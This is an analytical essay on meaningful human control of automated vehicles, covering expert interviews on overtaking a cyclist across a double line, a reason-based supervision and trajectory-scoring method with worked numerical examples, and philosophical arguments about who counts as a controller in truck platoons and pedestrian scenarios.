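In the second part of the interview, the experts watched a short video of a conflict and read a description of it. A passenger is on her way to an important meeting and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if her automated car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, for safety reasons. No safe place to pass is in view, but the opposite lane is currently empty.

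The interviewer asked what everyone on the road would do next and why, what else might influence them, and when their intentions might conflict. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, the journal version of the chapter, that they deliberately did not ask what the car should do. Some experts volunteered an opinion anyway, and the researchers kept these recommendations separate from the predictions.

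Those who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly said that its makers had programmed it to obey the law, or that passing would be unsafe. Others predicted that the car would overtake, but five of them expected the human driver to take control and do it, usually because she would be late or frustrated. One of the five thought that waiting behind a cyclist beside an empty lane would look "stupid" to human drivers.

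Suryana cites six experts who thought the car should overtake, even across the double line, and one who thought it should stay behind. The one who disagreed was the only expert in the legal aspects of automated vehicles. The six accepted that overtaking might break the law, provided the car could do it safely. They argued that a slow car would hold up traffic, which could frustrate other drivers, raise emissions and lead to risky behaviour. Some added that following a cyclist closely puts the cyclist under stress.

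The experts also drew opposite conclusions from the same reason. One said safety favoured staying behind the cyclist because passing is risky, and another said it favoured overtaking because a slow car disturbs the traffic around it. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the law, which could lead experts to different answers even if they agreed on every principle. The scenario did not specify a country, and an expert in Britain assumed British law, under which he thought a driver may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour, while others assumed a strict ban.

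Next, the experts ranked the intentions of three people. The passenger wanted to pass the cyclist and reach the office on time, the cyclist wanted a safe distance from the car, and the policymaker wanted both to keep to their lanes for everyone's safety. One expert refused, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide what the car does, not a trade-off between preferences. None of the other 17 put the passenger first or the cyclist last. Suryana reports only how often each person came first, second and third, but those totals are compatible with just one distribution:

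| First | Second | Third | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Passenger | Policymaker | 7 |
| Cyclist | Policymaker | Passenger | 5 |
| Policymaker | Cyclist | Passenger | 5 |

Experts who put the cyclist first cited the cyclist's lack of protection and a moral obligation to minimise harm. Those who put the policymaker first stressed that common rules make traffic safe and predictable for everybody. Many thought arriving on time mattered less than other people's safety, particularly because the car already protected the passenger.

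Suryana concludes that the safety of vulnerable road users comes first, the safety of the road system second and individual convenience last. This is a fair summary of the group, because a majority supports each step. But only five of the 17 experts gave that order, and the most common order put the passenger above the policymaker. Ten experts ranked the policymaker above the passenger and seven did the opposite, so two experts could have reversed the result by changing their minds. All 17 ranked the cyclist above the passenger, so that result is much more secure.

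### The three guidelines

From the explanations and the rankings Suryana derives three guidelines for the cyclist case:

1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users takes priority over the interests of better protected ones, such as the car's passengers.
2. The car obeys the law by default. It may depart from the law within narrow limits if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable road users or harm collective interests, for instance by causing discomfort, confusion or indirect risks, provided that safety is fully maintained.
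3. Any departure must serve the public good and not just the convenience of the people in the car.

These guidelines differ from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm, which would block the passenger's wish to overtake because the traffic law is more distal. The experts gave the law less weight when they thought breaking it would do more good than harm, however distal or general it was. Here they reasoned more like Mecacci and colleagues, who accept that a driver is sometimes right to cross a solid line.

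The third guideline is the easiest to test. As with the taxi's passing distance, an inspector could vary only how much of a hurry the passenger is in. If the car crosses the line when she is late and stays behind when she has plenty of time, it is breaking the law for her convenience.

The second guideline leaves much more open to interpretation. Nearly every slow car causes somebody some discomfort, so a generous reading of the exception would allow the car to cross the line almost whenever it met a cyclist. A strict reading of "fully maintained" could rule out crossing altogether, since no safe place to pass is in view in the scenario described. The guideline also needs a rule about alternatives. If a car close behind makes the cyclist nervous, for example, it can drop back without breaking the law. Mecacci and colleagues' condition that no legal alternative be reasonably available would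 supply this rule.

The ranking also does not determine which manoeuvre the car should make. A car can give a cyclist the safe distance they want by staying well behind or by passing with plenty of room. A designer who ranks the cyclist first still has to find out which the cyclist would prefer.

### From what experts think to what matters

All 17 experts ranked the cyclist above the passenger. Most people would probably agree that a car should do the same, but the experts' ranking does not establish that it should. Suryana and colleagues adopt Veluwenkamp's view that a system should track good reasons, not motives. Experts can overlook a good reason or cite something that does not count as one.

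Expert opinion can still be good evidence, but it is better evidence for some claims than for others. A traffic psychologist is well placed to say whether drivers lose concentration when a car does most of the driving. If they do, that is a reason not to rely on them. But knowledge of motion planning or software testing gives nobody special authority to say whether a cyclist's comfort justifies breaking a traffic law. The interviews are therefore more useful for finding considerations that a designer might overlook than for deciding how much weight each should get.

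Suryana and colleagues define reasons as justifications, but their coding scheme describes strategic and tactical reasons as "motivations or intentions". The difference matters in the cyclist case, where most of the questions asked for predictions. An expert who says that the driver will take over because she doesn't want to be late has explained the driver's behaviour without saying that avoiding lateness is a good reason to cross the line. Suryana separates predictions from recommendations when he counts reasons, but uses both to work out which reasons the experts treated as more important. Nobody asked the experts what the car should do, so the six who favoured overtaking and the one who did not are only those who volunteered a view, and their numbers don't show what the whole group thought.

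### People outside the panel

The researchers selected people for their knowledge of automated vehicles. Some of them may well be cyclists, but the study did not ask anyone to speak as a cyclist, a pedestrian or a passenger. The researchers wrote the cyclist's wish for a safe distance into the ranking question themselves, and the experts said that a car close behind would be stressful. Cyclists might confirm both points, but they might also say that a car pulling out to pass frightens them more than one that waits behind them, which would remove one of the arguments for crossing the line.

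The mix of professions probably affected the result too. Only one of the 18 participants was a legal expert, so it is impossible to tell whether lawyers generally think the car should stay behind or whether this was one person's view. A panel with six lawyers might have treated the law as much less flexible. Recruiting through personal networks and recommendations makes such imbalances more likely, because people tend to recommend colleagues who work on similar problems.

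One of the experts explained that norms also vary between countries. In the Netherlands, cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, but in California people might consider this improper or even immoral. The list of categories will probably apply to other places better than the order of priority. Safety, comfort and the law probably matter to driving in every country, but people in one country could refuse to accept a car that ever crosses a double line, while people in another could find it ridiculous for the car to wait.

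Suryana acknowledges much of this. He says that the findings reflect mainly Western norms, that his reading of the experts' unstated priorities is partly subjective, and that nobody has yet tested the guidelines in other situations. He has also narrowed his claims. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version that did not yet analyse the rankings, proposed a framework for routine ambiguous situations in general, whereas the dissertation ties its principle to overtaking a cyclist. He suggests that future studies include people such as regulators, insurers and urban planners. His examples do not include cyclists or passengers, even though their intentions were two of the three that he asked the experts to rank.

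A larger survey would show more accurately what people think, but it could still give the wrong answer. If most road users are drivers, a majority might well approve of passing cyclists more closely than is safe. Whom to ask depends on what a designer needs to know. Cyclists are the best source on what frightens them, and safety researchers on what injures them. Somebody with the authority to do so must decide how much delay other people must accept to spare cyclists that fear or risk, and knowing the facts does not by itself give either group that authority.

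## Turning people's reasons into scores for a vehicle's manoeuvres

After someone decides how much delay a cyclist's safety is worth, engineers must express that decision in terms a car can compute. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, made a first attempt and demonstrated it with a car overtaking a cyclist. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, went further, with software that checks during a trip whether the car's behaviour still fits people's reasons. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) added a way to choose between manoeuvres. Both 2025 papers became chapters of Suryana's dissertation.

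### A reason as a number from 0 to 1

On a narrow two-way road, the supervision software takes three people's reasons into account. The policymaker wants cars to keep to their lane, the cyclist wants to ride safely and comfortably, and the driver wants to arrive as soon as possible. For each person i, a function Rᵢ(x, u) gives a satisfaction score from 0 (complete dissatisfaction) to 1 (full satisfaction). Here x is the car's state (position, speed, heading and rate of turn) and u is its control input (acceleration and steering angle).

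In practice, the functions use only four measurements:

- y, how many metres the car is over the centre line;
- d, the distance in metres between the car and the cyclist;
- c, the total number of seconds the car has spent within 8 metres of the cyclist;
- b, the total number of seconds it has spent within 12 metres.

| Score | Equals 1 when | Otherwise equals |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | the car is on its own side | e^(−k₁y) |
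| Cyclist's safety | d is more than 8 | e^(−k₂(8 − d)) |
| Cyclist's comfort | d is more than 8, or c is less than 5 | e^(−k₃(c − 5)) |
| Driver | d is more than 12, or b is less than 10 | e^(−k₄(b − 10)) |

The cyclist's overall score is safety multiplied by comfort. The constants k₁ to k₄ determine how fast each score falls, and Suryana sets them all to 0.2. A car half a metre over the line therefore gives the policymaker 0.90, and a driver who has spent 12 seconds close behind the cyclist has a score of 0.67. (The dissertation's chapter on supervision prints the cyclist's safety formula with a sign reversed, so that the score would rise as the car came closer. The table follows the corrected formula in the next chapter.)

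Suryana bases the distances and times on studies of cyclists and drivers. He chose exponential functions partly because they are simple and partly because of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research on how people misjudge probabilities. He takes that research to imply that a risk suddenly seems much greater once it passes a threshold. The research is weak support for the particular curves, because it is about probabilities rather than how quickly a cyclist's comfort declines with each metre or second.

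### A supervisor beside the planner

The car in the experiment already had two layers of software. A planner searches a network of short, feasible movements for the cheapest path to the destination, using a standard search algorithm called A*. The cost of a path is

c₁ × length + c₂ × roughness + c₃ × closeness to obstacles + c₄ × use of forbidden areas,

where c₁ to c₄ are weights that the designers choose. A controller then repeatedly calculates the acceleration and steering that will keep the car near this path over the next few moments, within the car's physical limits.

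The supervisor runs alongside these two layers. At every time step it calculates each person's score Rᵢ and compares it with a threshold τᵢ, which is 0.7 for everyone. If any score is below its threshold, the supervisor triggers the planner to find a new path. Normally c₄ is so large that the planner treats the oncoming lane as an obstacle. After a trigger, the planner can temporarily lower c₄ and search for paths through that lane. Engineers can therefore add the supervisor without redesigning the planner or the controller.

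Suryana also states the requirement in a stricter form, as an optimisation problem. The car should minimise its total cost over a series of time steps, subject to the laws of motion, the limits on its controls, the need to stay in safe states, and the condition that Rᵢ ≥ τᵢ for every person. This version forbids any plan that takes anyone's score below 0.7. In the software he tested, a low score only prompts a new plan, which may itself take somebody's score below 0.7.

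No car could pass the cyclist under the strict version. With the constants above, the cyclist's score falls below 0.7 whenever the car is closer than about 6.2 metres, and the road in the later scoring experiment is only 7 metres wide. The same threshold is very lenient about breaking the lane rule. A car in the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line, which gives the policymaker a score of 0.705, so the car could stay there for the whole trip without that score triggering a new plan.

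### The simulated overtake

Suryana compared the same car with and without the supervisor in a simulation of the cyclist scenario. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed high because the car kept to its lane. The driver's score began to fall after 10 seconds and was close to zero by the end, while the cyclist's fluctuated and gradually declined.

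With the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds. At 11.5 seconds the supervisor detected that the driver's score had fallen below 0.7, and the planner found a path through the oncoming lane. The cyclist's and the policymaker's scores dropped during the pass, then all three returned to 1. The car reached its goal after 18 seconds, 17 seconds sooner than without the supervisor.

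The simulation shows that the trigger works and that the planner can respond to it. Only the supervised car had permission to cross the line, so its shorter trip is not evidence that overtaking was the right response. It crossed because the driver had waited too long, but one of Suryana's guidelines from the expert interviews is that a car should not break the law just for its occupants' convenience. He acknowledges that nobody has yet built the experts' priorities into the software.

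Lowering the penalty for forbidden areas is also the right response to only some of the problems that the supervisor can detect. It helps when the driver has waited too long, but would make matters worse if the policymaker's score had fallen. Suryana replies that the trigger only indicates that the current path may no longer fit somebody's reasons, and does not resolve conflicts. He leaves the choice of a new path to other methods and accepts that a threshold cannot capture how a driver judges oncoming traffic or visibility in hilly country. The car also responds late if the threshold is low and replans too often if it is high.

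### Scoring whole manoeuvres

The scoring method takes over once the supervisor has asked for a new path. The planner produces several candidates, the method gives each a score, and the planner passes the best one to the controller. Suryana describes the method for any number of people and reasons:

- h₁ to hₙ are the people, whom he calls agents. Agent hᵢ has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights of all n agents add up to 1.
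- rᵢⱼ is the jth reason of agent hᵢ. It has a weight αᵢⱼ, and the weights of one agent's reasons also add up to 1.
- Tₐ is a candidate trajectory, a series of p + 1 states of the car. The state sₐₗ is where the car is and how it is moving at step l, which happens at time tₗ.
- Eₗ describes where the other moving road users are at that time.
- fᵢⱼ(sₐₗ, Eₗ, tₗ) is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the car satisfies reason rᵢⱼ at that time.

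The calculation has four steps. It starts by averaging each reason's score over the whole trajectory:

Fᵢⱼ(Tₐ) = (1 / (p + 1)) × Σₗ fᵢⱼ(sₐₗ, Eₗ, tₗ)

It then combines each agent's reasons into a score for that agent, and the agents' scores into a total:

Sᵢ(Tₐ) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(Tₐ)

U(Tₐ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Sᵢ(Tₐ)

Finally it multiplies the total by a balance function B, which is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone:

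S(Tₐ) = B × U(Tₐ)

The planner selects the trajectory with the highest S. The balance function compares the actual weights with ideal weights vᵢ, which Suryana normally takes to be equal, so that vᵢ = 1/n:

B = (1 − √((1/n) Σᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ)²) / √(Σᵢvᵢ²)) × minᵢ(wᵢ / vᵢ)

The part in brackets shrinks as the weights move away from the ideal. The last factor is the smallest ratio of an agent's weight to its ideal weight, so B is 0 if any agent's weight is 0. With equal weights, B is 1. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.404, but the dissertation gives 0.487, which is the result without the division by √(Σᵢvᵢ²).

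### Four candidate trajectories

In the experiment, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a country road with two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide. The speed limit is 30 km/h and nothing is coming the other way. The policymaker, driver and cyclist have one reason each, with much the same functions as before. The planner offers four trajectories:

| Trajectory | What the car does | Whom it favours, according to Suryana |
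|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Overtakes with a small gap | Driver |
| T₂ | Overtakes with a medium gap | Driver and cyclist, with some regard for the policymaker |
| T₃ | Overtakes with a large gap, far into the oncoming lane | Cyclist and driver |
| T₄ | Stays behind | Policymaker |

Suryana plots the scores but doesn't list their numerical values. With equal weights, T₁ scores highest and T₄ lowest. When he varies the weights, T₁ scores highest if the driver has the most weight, T₃ if the cyclist does, and T₄ if the policymaker does. Small changes in the weights can change which trajectory scores highest. He concludes that no trajectory is best for every set of weights.

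With equal weights, the method selects the pass that leaves the cyclist the least room, even though the experts' rankings all put the cyclist above the passenger. Suryana and colleagues say the method does not endorse breaking the law and only reveals tensions between people's reasons. But they also say the small-gap pass satisfies the tracking requirement better than staying behind does. A designer who accepted this would have a reason to build a car that overtakes.

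The results contain no region where the medium gap, which looks like the natural compromise, wins outright. The regions without a single winner are ties. A weighted sum can easily produce this result. Suppose one option gives two people scores of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a compromise gives each of them 0.45. If the weights sum to 1, the compromise always totals 0.45 and one of the other options always totals at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the compromise win.

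### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented for illustration. Three agents each have one reason, and the car has three options:

| | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Narrow pass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Wide pass | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, the narrow pass has a total of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.733. The same calculation for other weights gives the following totals, with the winner in bold:

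| Weights (policymaker, driver, cyclist) | Stay behind | Narrow pass | Wide pass | B | Winner's total × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.600 | **0.733** | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.733 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.560 | 0.600 | **0.660** | 0.404 | 0.267 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | **0.880** | 0.850 | 0.630 | 0.129 | 0.113 |

Giving the cyclist more weight makes the wide pass win, and giving the policymaker much more weight keeps the car behind the cyclist. A small difference in weight can change which manoeuvre wins. If the policymaker and the driver have equal weights, the narrow pass wins when the cyclist's weight is 0.42 and the wide pass wins when it is 0.44.

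The balance function, B, depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all three totals in a row by the same number and does not change which manoeuvre scores highest in that row. It makes a difference only if the designer also lets the software choose the weights. Without B, staying behind with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has the highest score in the table, 0.880. With B, that combination scores 0.113, and the narrow pass with equal weights has the highest score, 0.733.

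Suryana suggests that designers who want a car to comply strictly with the law may have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights. But adjusting the function could not change the car's choice for any fixed set of weights. The function also does little to protect someone with a tiny weight. If one agent has a weight of 0.001, every total becomes very small, but the car still chooses the option that suits everyone else.

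A weight of exactly zero makes every total 0, so the method cannot choose at all. Someone might reasonably think that a driver's hurry should count for nothing in deciding whether to break the law, but the method cannot express this view by giving the driver a weight of zero.

A balance term could affect the choice if it depended on how well each person fares. For example, we could multiply each option's total by the lowest of the three people's scores for that option. With equal weights, staying behind then scores 0.18, the narrow pass 0.29 and the wide pass 0.42. The wide pass scores highest because nobody does very badly under it.

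### Where the weights come from

The weights determine whose reasons count and how much, but the method has no procedure for setting them. Suryana calls equal weighting a key limitation and wants future research to find principled ways to assign weights and examine whether they should change with the situation. His concluding chapter says that vulnerable road users' safety consistently received the highest weight, but the experiment started from equal weights and then varied them.

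The ranking from his interviews, with the cyclist first, the policymaker second and the passenger third, would not be enough to fill this gap. All the weights below follow that order, and each set makes a different option win in the worked example:

| Cyclist | Policymaker | Driver | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | Narrow pass |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Wide pass |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Stay behind |

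To choose between these sets, someone would have to say how much more the cyclist matters than the policymaker, which the experts did not do. (Any such figure also assumes that their reasons have a common measure.)

Equal weights still reflect a choice by the designer, who decides which agents to list. If we add a cyclists' association to the worked example as a fourth agent, with the same scores as the cyclist, each weight falls to a quarter and the wide pass beats the narrow one by 0.675 to 0.650, even though nothing on the road has changed. The actual experiment also leaves out people whom the experts mentioned, such as drivers stuck behind the car.

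The shapes of the functions also act as weights, though less visibly. Suppose a car passes 1.5 metres from the cyclist and is just at the centre line (y = 0). Moving one metre further out lowers the policymaker's score by 0.18 and, with the 8-metre threshold, raises the cyclist's safety score by only 0.06. With equal weights, the loss is larger than the gain, which may help explain why the small gap ranked first. If k₁ were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the policymaker's score would fall by less than 0.05, and the extra metre would be worthwhile at that moment.

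Suryana treats breaking the lane rule as a matter of degree, but points out that others, such as a police officer, may think a car either complies or does not. In the worked example, if any crossing scored 0 for the policymaker and the weights were equal, staying behind would score highest, at 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the wide pass and 0.43 for the narrow one. A regulator and a manufacturer could therefore agree on the weights but still disagree about how the car should behave, because they drew the scoring curve differently.

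Suryana's defence is that the method makes such choices visible. A regulator could check whether a car's manoeuvres match its stated priorities without seeing the manufacturer's source code, or work backwards from a manoeuvre to the weights that might have produced it. This is an advantage over software whose trade-offs nobody can inspect. But working backwards gives only a range of weights. In the worked example, if the policymaker and the driver count equally, a wide pass shows only that the cyclist's weight is above about 0.43. The regulator also needs to know the functions, because different weights combined with different functions could produce the same behaviour.

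### Distance and delay as stand-ins for reasons

Each function replaces a reason with something a car can measure. The policymaker's reason, for instance, is to keep the road safe by having cars obey the rules, but the function measures only the distance over the centre line. A given distance gets the same score on an empty straight road as before a blind bend, although the danger that justifies the rule is greater at the bend. The planner's other safety checks may still prevent a collision.

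The cyclist's function does not account for speed, so a car that passes at 30 km/h gets the same score as one that passes at 10 km/h if both keep the same distance for the same time. A car two metres behind the cyclist also gets the same score as one two metres to the side. Even distance changes the score surprisingly little. With the 8-metre threshold, the safety score while the car is alongside is 0.27 for a pass at 1.5 metres and 0.22 for a pass at half a metre.

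Averaging over the trajectory almost removes that difference. If the car spends 2 seconds of a 20-second plan beside the cyclist and the rest more than 8 metres away, ignoring the approach, the cyclist's average score is 0.93 when the car passes at 1.5 metres and 0.92 when it passes at half a metre. Suryana notes that designers can replace the average with another operation. Using the lowest score at any moment would at least prevent a long safe stretch from hiding a brief danger.

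The driver's function has the most serious fault. It is meant to represent efficiency, but it measures how many seconds the car spends within 12 metres of the cyclist, not how late the driver will be. If the car stays 13 metres behind from the start, the driver, cyclist and policymaker all get scores of 1, even if the car travels at 5 km/h for an hour. No overtaking manoeuvre could score higher than this plan, whatever the weights, although the plan completely defeats the driver's reason. The planner in the experiment did not offer this plan, and T₄ scored badly because it followed the cyclist closely.

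Such a mismatch matters more when the software uses a score to choose a manoeuvre than when it only monitors one. In ordinary traffic, time spent close behind a slow cyclist may indicate delay fairly well. But a planner that maximises the score will select for any path that raises it, including one that leaves the driver just as late. Adding the expected arrival time to the driver's function would remove this fault, but designers would have to search for others in the same way.

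Calvert and Mecacci warned that quantifying society's values would require extensive research and would still convey only "a small subset of reality", so they restricted their calculations to one precisely defined case. Suryana likewise presents his functions as adjustable examples rather than universal models, and suggests studying whether people feel that a car tracks their reasons. For example, cyclists could rate passes at different speeds and distances, and engineers could redraw the curve to fit the ratings.

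Besides a better curve, the driver's function needs to take context into account. Suryana concludes from his interviews that reasons are not "fixed cost terms", because what a reason requires depends on the context. Yet his driver's score always begins to fall after 10 seconds of close following, and it falls just as fast for someone enjoying the view as for someone late for a meeting.

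## Who counts as a controller

Suryana's method gives weight to the reasons of the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker, but this does not mean all three control the car. The cyclist may not know the car is behind her. Researchers disagree about what else, if anything, a person needs to count as a controller.

On the broadest view, anyone involved in designing, using or regulating a system can be a controller if the system reflects their reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include designers and policymakers as well as drivers, and say that even a company, a society or a state could have meaningful human control. Mecacci and colleagues hold that people guide a system by expressing reasons that it follows, and that an engineer or a legislator can do this years before a car sets off. This view makes full automation compatible with human control, because a car without a driver still has people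 who designed and approved it.

A narrower view is that the controller is whoever has the job of driving or operating the system. In *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for manufacturers, road authorities and regulators, Calvert, Johnsen and George say that in current practice the driver is always responsible and must intervene immediately if necessary. The advantage is that everyone knows in advance who will have to answer for an accident. But Calvert and colleagues call the approach one-sided and unsuitable for a future in which people read the newspaper while the car drives. Similarly, in Baum and colleagues' 2026 account of AI agents, the research leader is in charge because of her role.

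Veluwenkamp rejects the link between responsiveness and control. He thinks a system should respond to good reasons, but many good reasons belong to nobody in particular, so only the tracing condition can identify the people in control. By contrast, Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* treats responsibility as vital but separate from control, because control is meaningful only if it affects how the system behaves. On that view, knowing that one will be blamed cannot make anyone a controller. Veluwenkamp could reply that tracing also requires people to understand what the system can do, which affects how they design and use it.

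### The platoon that missed its exit

In truck platooning, several lorries drive close together to save fuel, and the following lorries automatically copy the speed and course of the first. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) considers lorries 0.3 seconds apart, which is less than 7 metres at 80 km/h. At that distance, a following driver cannot react to an emergency in time, and the lorry in front blocks almost all of the driver's view. Drivers can need up to 20 seconds to regain a good understanding of the traffic, and sometimes more than 30 seconds to prepare to take over.

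In one fictional example, a platoon is delivering cargo from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. The lead driver has had bad experiences with the signposted exit and wants to take the next one, but tells nobody because he is afraid of losing face. Some of the following drivers notice that he is passing the exit, grab the wheel and leave the motorway. The others follow him and end up stranded in a provincial town. Mr Bos, the head of the company, fires all the drivers who arrive late, reasoning that each of them sat at a working steering wheel and could have turned it.

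Calvert and colleagues disagree with him. They conclude that only the lead driver had meaningful human control. The platoon responded to his intention to drive on and to his plan to avoid the exit. He also understood that his lorry set the route and that others would hold him responsible for it. The drivers who missed the exit had the same destination in mind as those who took it, but their lorries responded to the leader's plan instead of theirs.

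More surprisingly, Calvert and colleagues also deny that the drivers who took the exit had meaningful control. These drivers were lucky to notice in time. If they hadn't steered, their lorries would have gone against their plan to reach the port, as the other drivers' lorries did. This is a good use of the tracking condition, which concerns what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it did.

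The leader's control also looks weaker under the same test. If the following drivers had all been alert, they would have left at the exit, and he would have driven on alone. Both his control over their lorries and their own depended on whether they noticed. He still had the better claim to control, because the lorries followed his plan unless somebody intervened. But the difference is one of degree, and Calvert and colleagues accept that control comes in degrees.

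The case also leaves out people who would shape a real platoon. Suppose the company has a planner who schedules deliveries, the lorries' maker has programmed them to follow the leader, and a road authority has put up the signs. The table shows who controlled the lorries that missed the exit, according to each view:

| Agent | What they want | Anyone whose reasons the system reflects | The designated driver | Tracing alone |
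|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead driver | To skip the signposted exit | Yes | Yes, if he is in charge of the whole platoon | Yes |
| Following drivers who missed the exit | To reach the port on time | No | Yes, if each is in charge of his own lorry | Only if they knew how little they could monitor |
| Company planner | Prompt delivery and low fuel use | No | No | Only if the planner understands platooning and its risks |
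| Maker | Lorries that copy the leader | Yes, if someone there also meets the tracing condition | No | Yes, if someone there understands the system and their responsibility |
| Road authority | Lorries that use the signposted exit | No | No | Only if someone there understood the system when approving it |

The broadest view also counts the maker as a controller. Calvert and colleagues say that the lorries missed the exit because of a design choice, not a malfunction. If the maker had wanted each lorry to keep to its own driver's destination, the lorries would have taken the exit. The maker's reasons therefore help explain why they missed it, but Calvert and colleagues assess only the drivers. They mention manufacturers and policymakers as people who should take their advice.

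The planner and the road authority did not control this turn, but the platoon still reflected some of their reasons. It kept a short gap, which saved fuel as the planner wanted, and presumably obeyed the authority's speed limit. On the broadest view, then, one has to ask who controls a particular piece of behaviour, such as the choice of exit or the distance between lorries, rather than who controls the platoon in general.

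If the controller is the designated driver, the result depends on who designates the driver. Mr Bos puts each driver in charge of his own lorry and can therefore blame them all. Calvert and colleagues argue that a following driver should not be responsible for his lorry's movements while it is in the platoon, because he could not take over in a critical situation. Their argument is convincing for an emergency stop, but less so for a motorway exit, which drivers can usually expect well in advance. Calvert and colleagues also note that control is only one possible requirement for responsibility.

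Calvert and colleagues do not seem to hold this view. They wrote, in a sentence Veluwenkamp quotes, that drivers are fully responsible insofar as the vehicle responds to their intentions, but they were describing ordinary operational control. They go on to say that meaningful human control requires more, including responsiveness to plans.

The tracing condition has a different weakness, which is that someone can satisfy it without having had any part in the decision in question. Suppose an engineer at the manufacturer wrote the braking software, understands the platoon thoroughly and accepts that she is answerable for its behaviour. She satisfies the condition as well as the lead driver does, but she had nothing to do with the choice of exit. The platoon would have taken the signposted exit if the lead driver had wanted it to, whatever she preferred. To distinguish the two, we seem to need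 the kind of responsiveness that Veluwenkamp sets aside.

He could reasonably answer that tracing means following an outcome back to a particular decision, in this case the lead driver's. If so, understanding and accepting responsibility are not enough to make someone a controller, and the account must also specify what connects a person to an outcome. A causal connection might be enough, but it would also lead back to the maker's decision to have the lorries follow.

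Calvert and colleagues suggest a better design, in which each lorry follows the leader only while the leader's reasons are compatible with those of its own driver. The lorries in the story would then have left the motorway by themselves, and Mr Bos would have had no reason to fire anyone for failing to turn the wheel. On the broadest view, every following driver would have had more control over his lorry than before, even though he did less.

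### Pedestrians as controllers

In a city, automated cars share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who can find it hard to predict what the cars will do. Mecacci and colleagues discuss three ways to improve coordination, which they take from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids:

- Automated cars could imitate human drivers. This would make them more predictable, but the makers would decide when to bend the traffic rules.
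- People could adapt to the cars, for example by using speed limiters or wearing devices that buzz to warn pedestrians of danger. Some control would then pass from road users to the state or to designers.
- Human drivers could take over in difficult situations. They may be unable to do this safely, and manufacturers could use contracts to make them responsible anyway.

Mecacci and colleagues see each of these as a problem about who has control. They propose designing traffic so that as many participants as possible count as controllers at any time. In their zebra crossing example, the cars respond to a pedestrian who crosses lawfully, so she is a controller. The drivers can remain controllers too, provided they also want to respect the rules and let her cross.

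The proposal becomes difficult when it adds the tracing condition, which requires controllers to be capable, knowledgeable and aware of their role. Under the proposal, designers must ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of anyone who does not meet these requirements. The proposal leaves the question of how suitable a pedestrian is for this role partly to empirical research. It also suggests teaching pedestrians and cyclists how to deal with automated traffic.

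Taken literally, this requirement absurdly implies that automated cars should not respond to the reasons of a four-year-old who runs onto the crossing, because she knows nothing about the cars and is not answerable for what they do. Mecacci and colleagues can explain why the cars must stop for her in the same way that they explain why cars must not hit a reckless pedestrian, which is that the road authority requires safety. Other people's reasons then protect the child, although she is not a controller.

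An adult pedestrian might also prefer not to be a controller and simply want automated cars to stop. Mecacci and colleagues accept that spreading control and responsibility more evenly requires education. But they point out that pedestrians have no choice about whether automated cars appear on the road, and they quote a European Commission expert group that wanted the cars to adapt to vulnerable road users instead of the other way round. A pedestrian who had to take lessons and share the blame for accidents would be doing some of the adapting herself.

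### The crash victim

Someone can have a strong interest in what a car does without controlling it. When John's car stopped at the wreck against his will, it served the victims' interest in being rescued rather than his wish to go home. If people controlled a car whenever it reflected their reasons, even an unconscious victim would have controlled John's car.

This sounds plausible only because "her reasons" can mean either what she needs or what she wants. If she were awake and unhurt, had already called her brother, and wanted strangers to leave her alone, the car would still stop because the law requires drivers to. It would respond to the legislators' wish to protect people in accidents, but not to her wishes. The broadest view could therefore exclude her by counting only what people want or intend.

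Someone who thinks tracking concerns good reasons cannot use that solution. The danger to an injured victim is a reason for the car to stop, whatever anyone wants, and it is as much her reason as anyone else's. Counting only people's wishes also gives the wrong result in some cases. If cars also responded when a victim waved them on, they would respond to what she wants, as a driver does when a pedestrian waves him through, and perhaps she would then have a little control.

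Somebody who lies down in the road to stop the traffic has rather more control than the unconscious victim, and may be to blame if a car behind fails to brake. The tracing condition explains the difference, because he knows what effect he is having and that others can hold him to account for it, while she doesn't know that the car exists.

The broadest view can therefore distinguish controllers from people whose interests the car protects, but only if it includes the tracing condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include tracing as a criterion alongside tracking. If the controller is the person designated as the driver, the victim is easy to exclude because nobody gave her that role. But defining the controller this way also excludes the man lying in the road, although he deliberately makes the cars stop.

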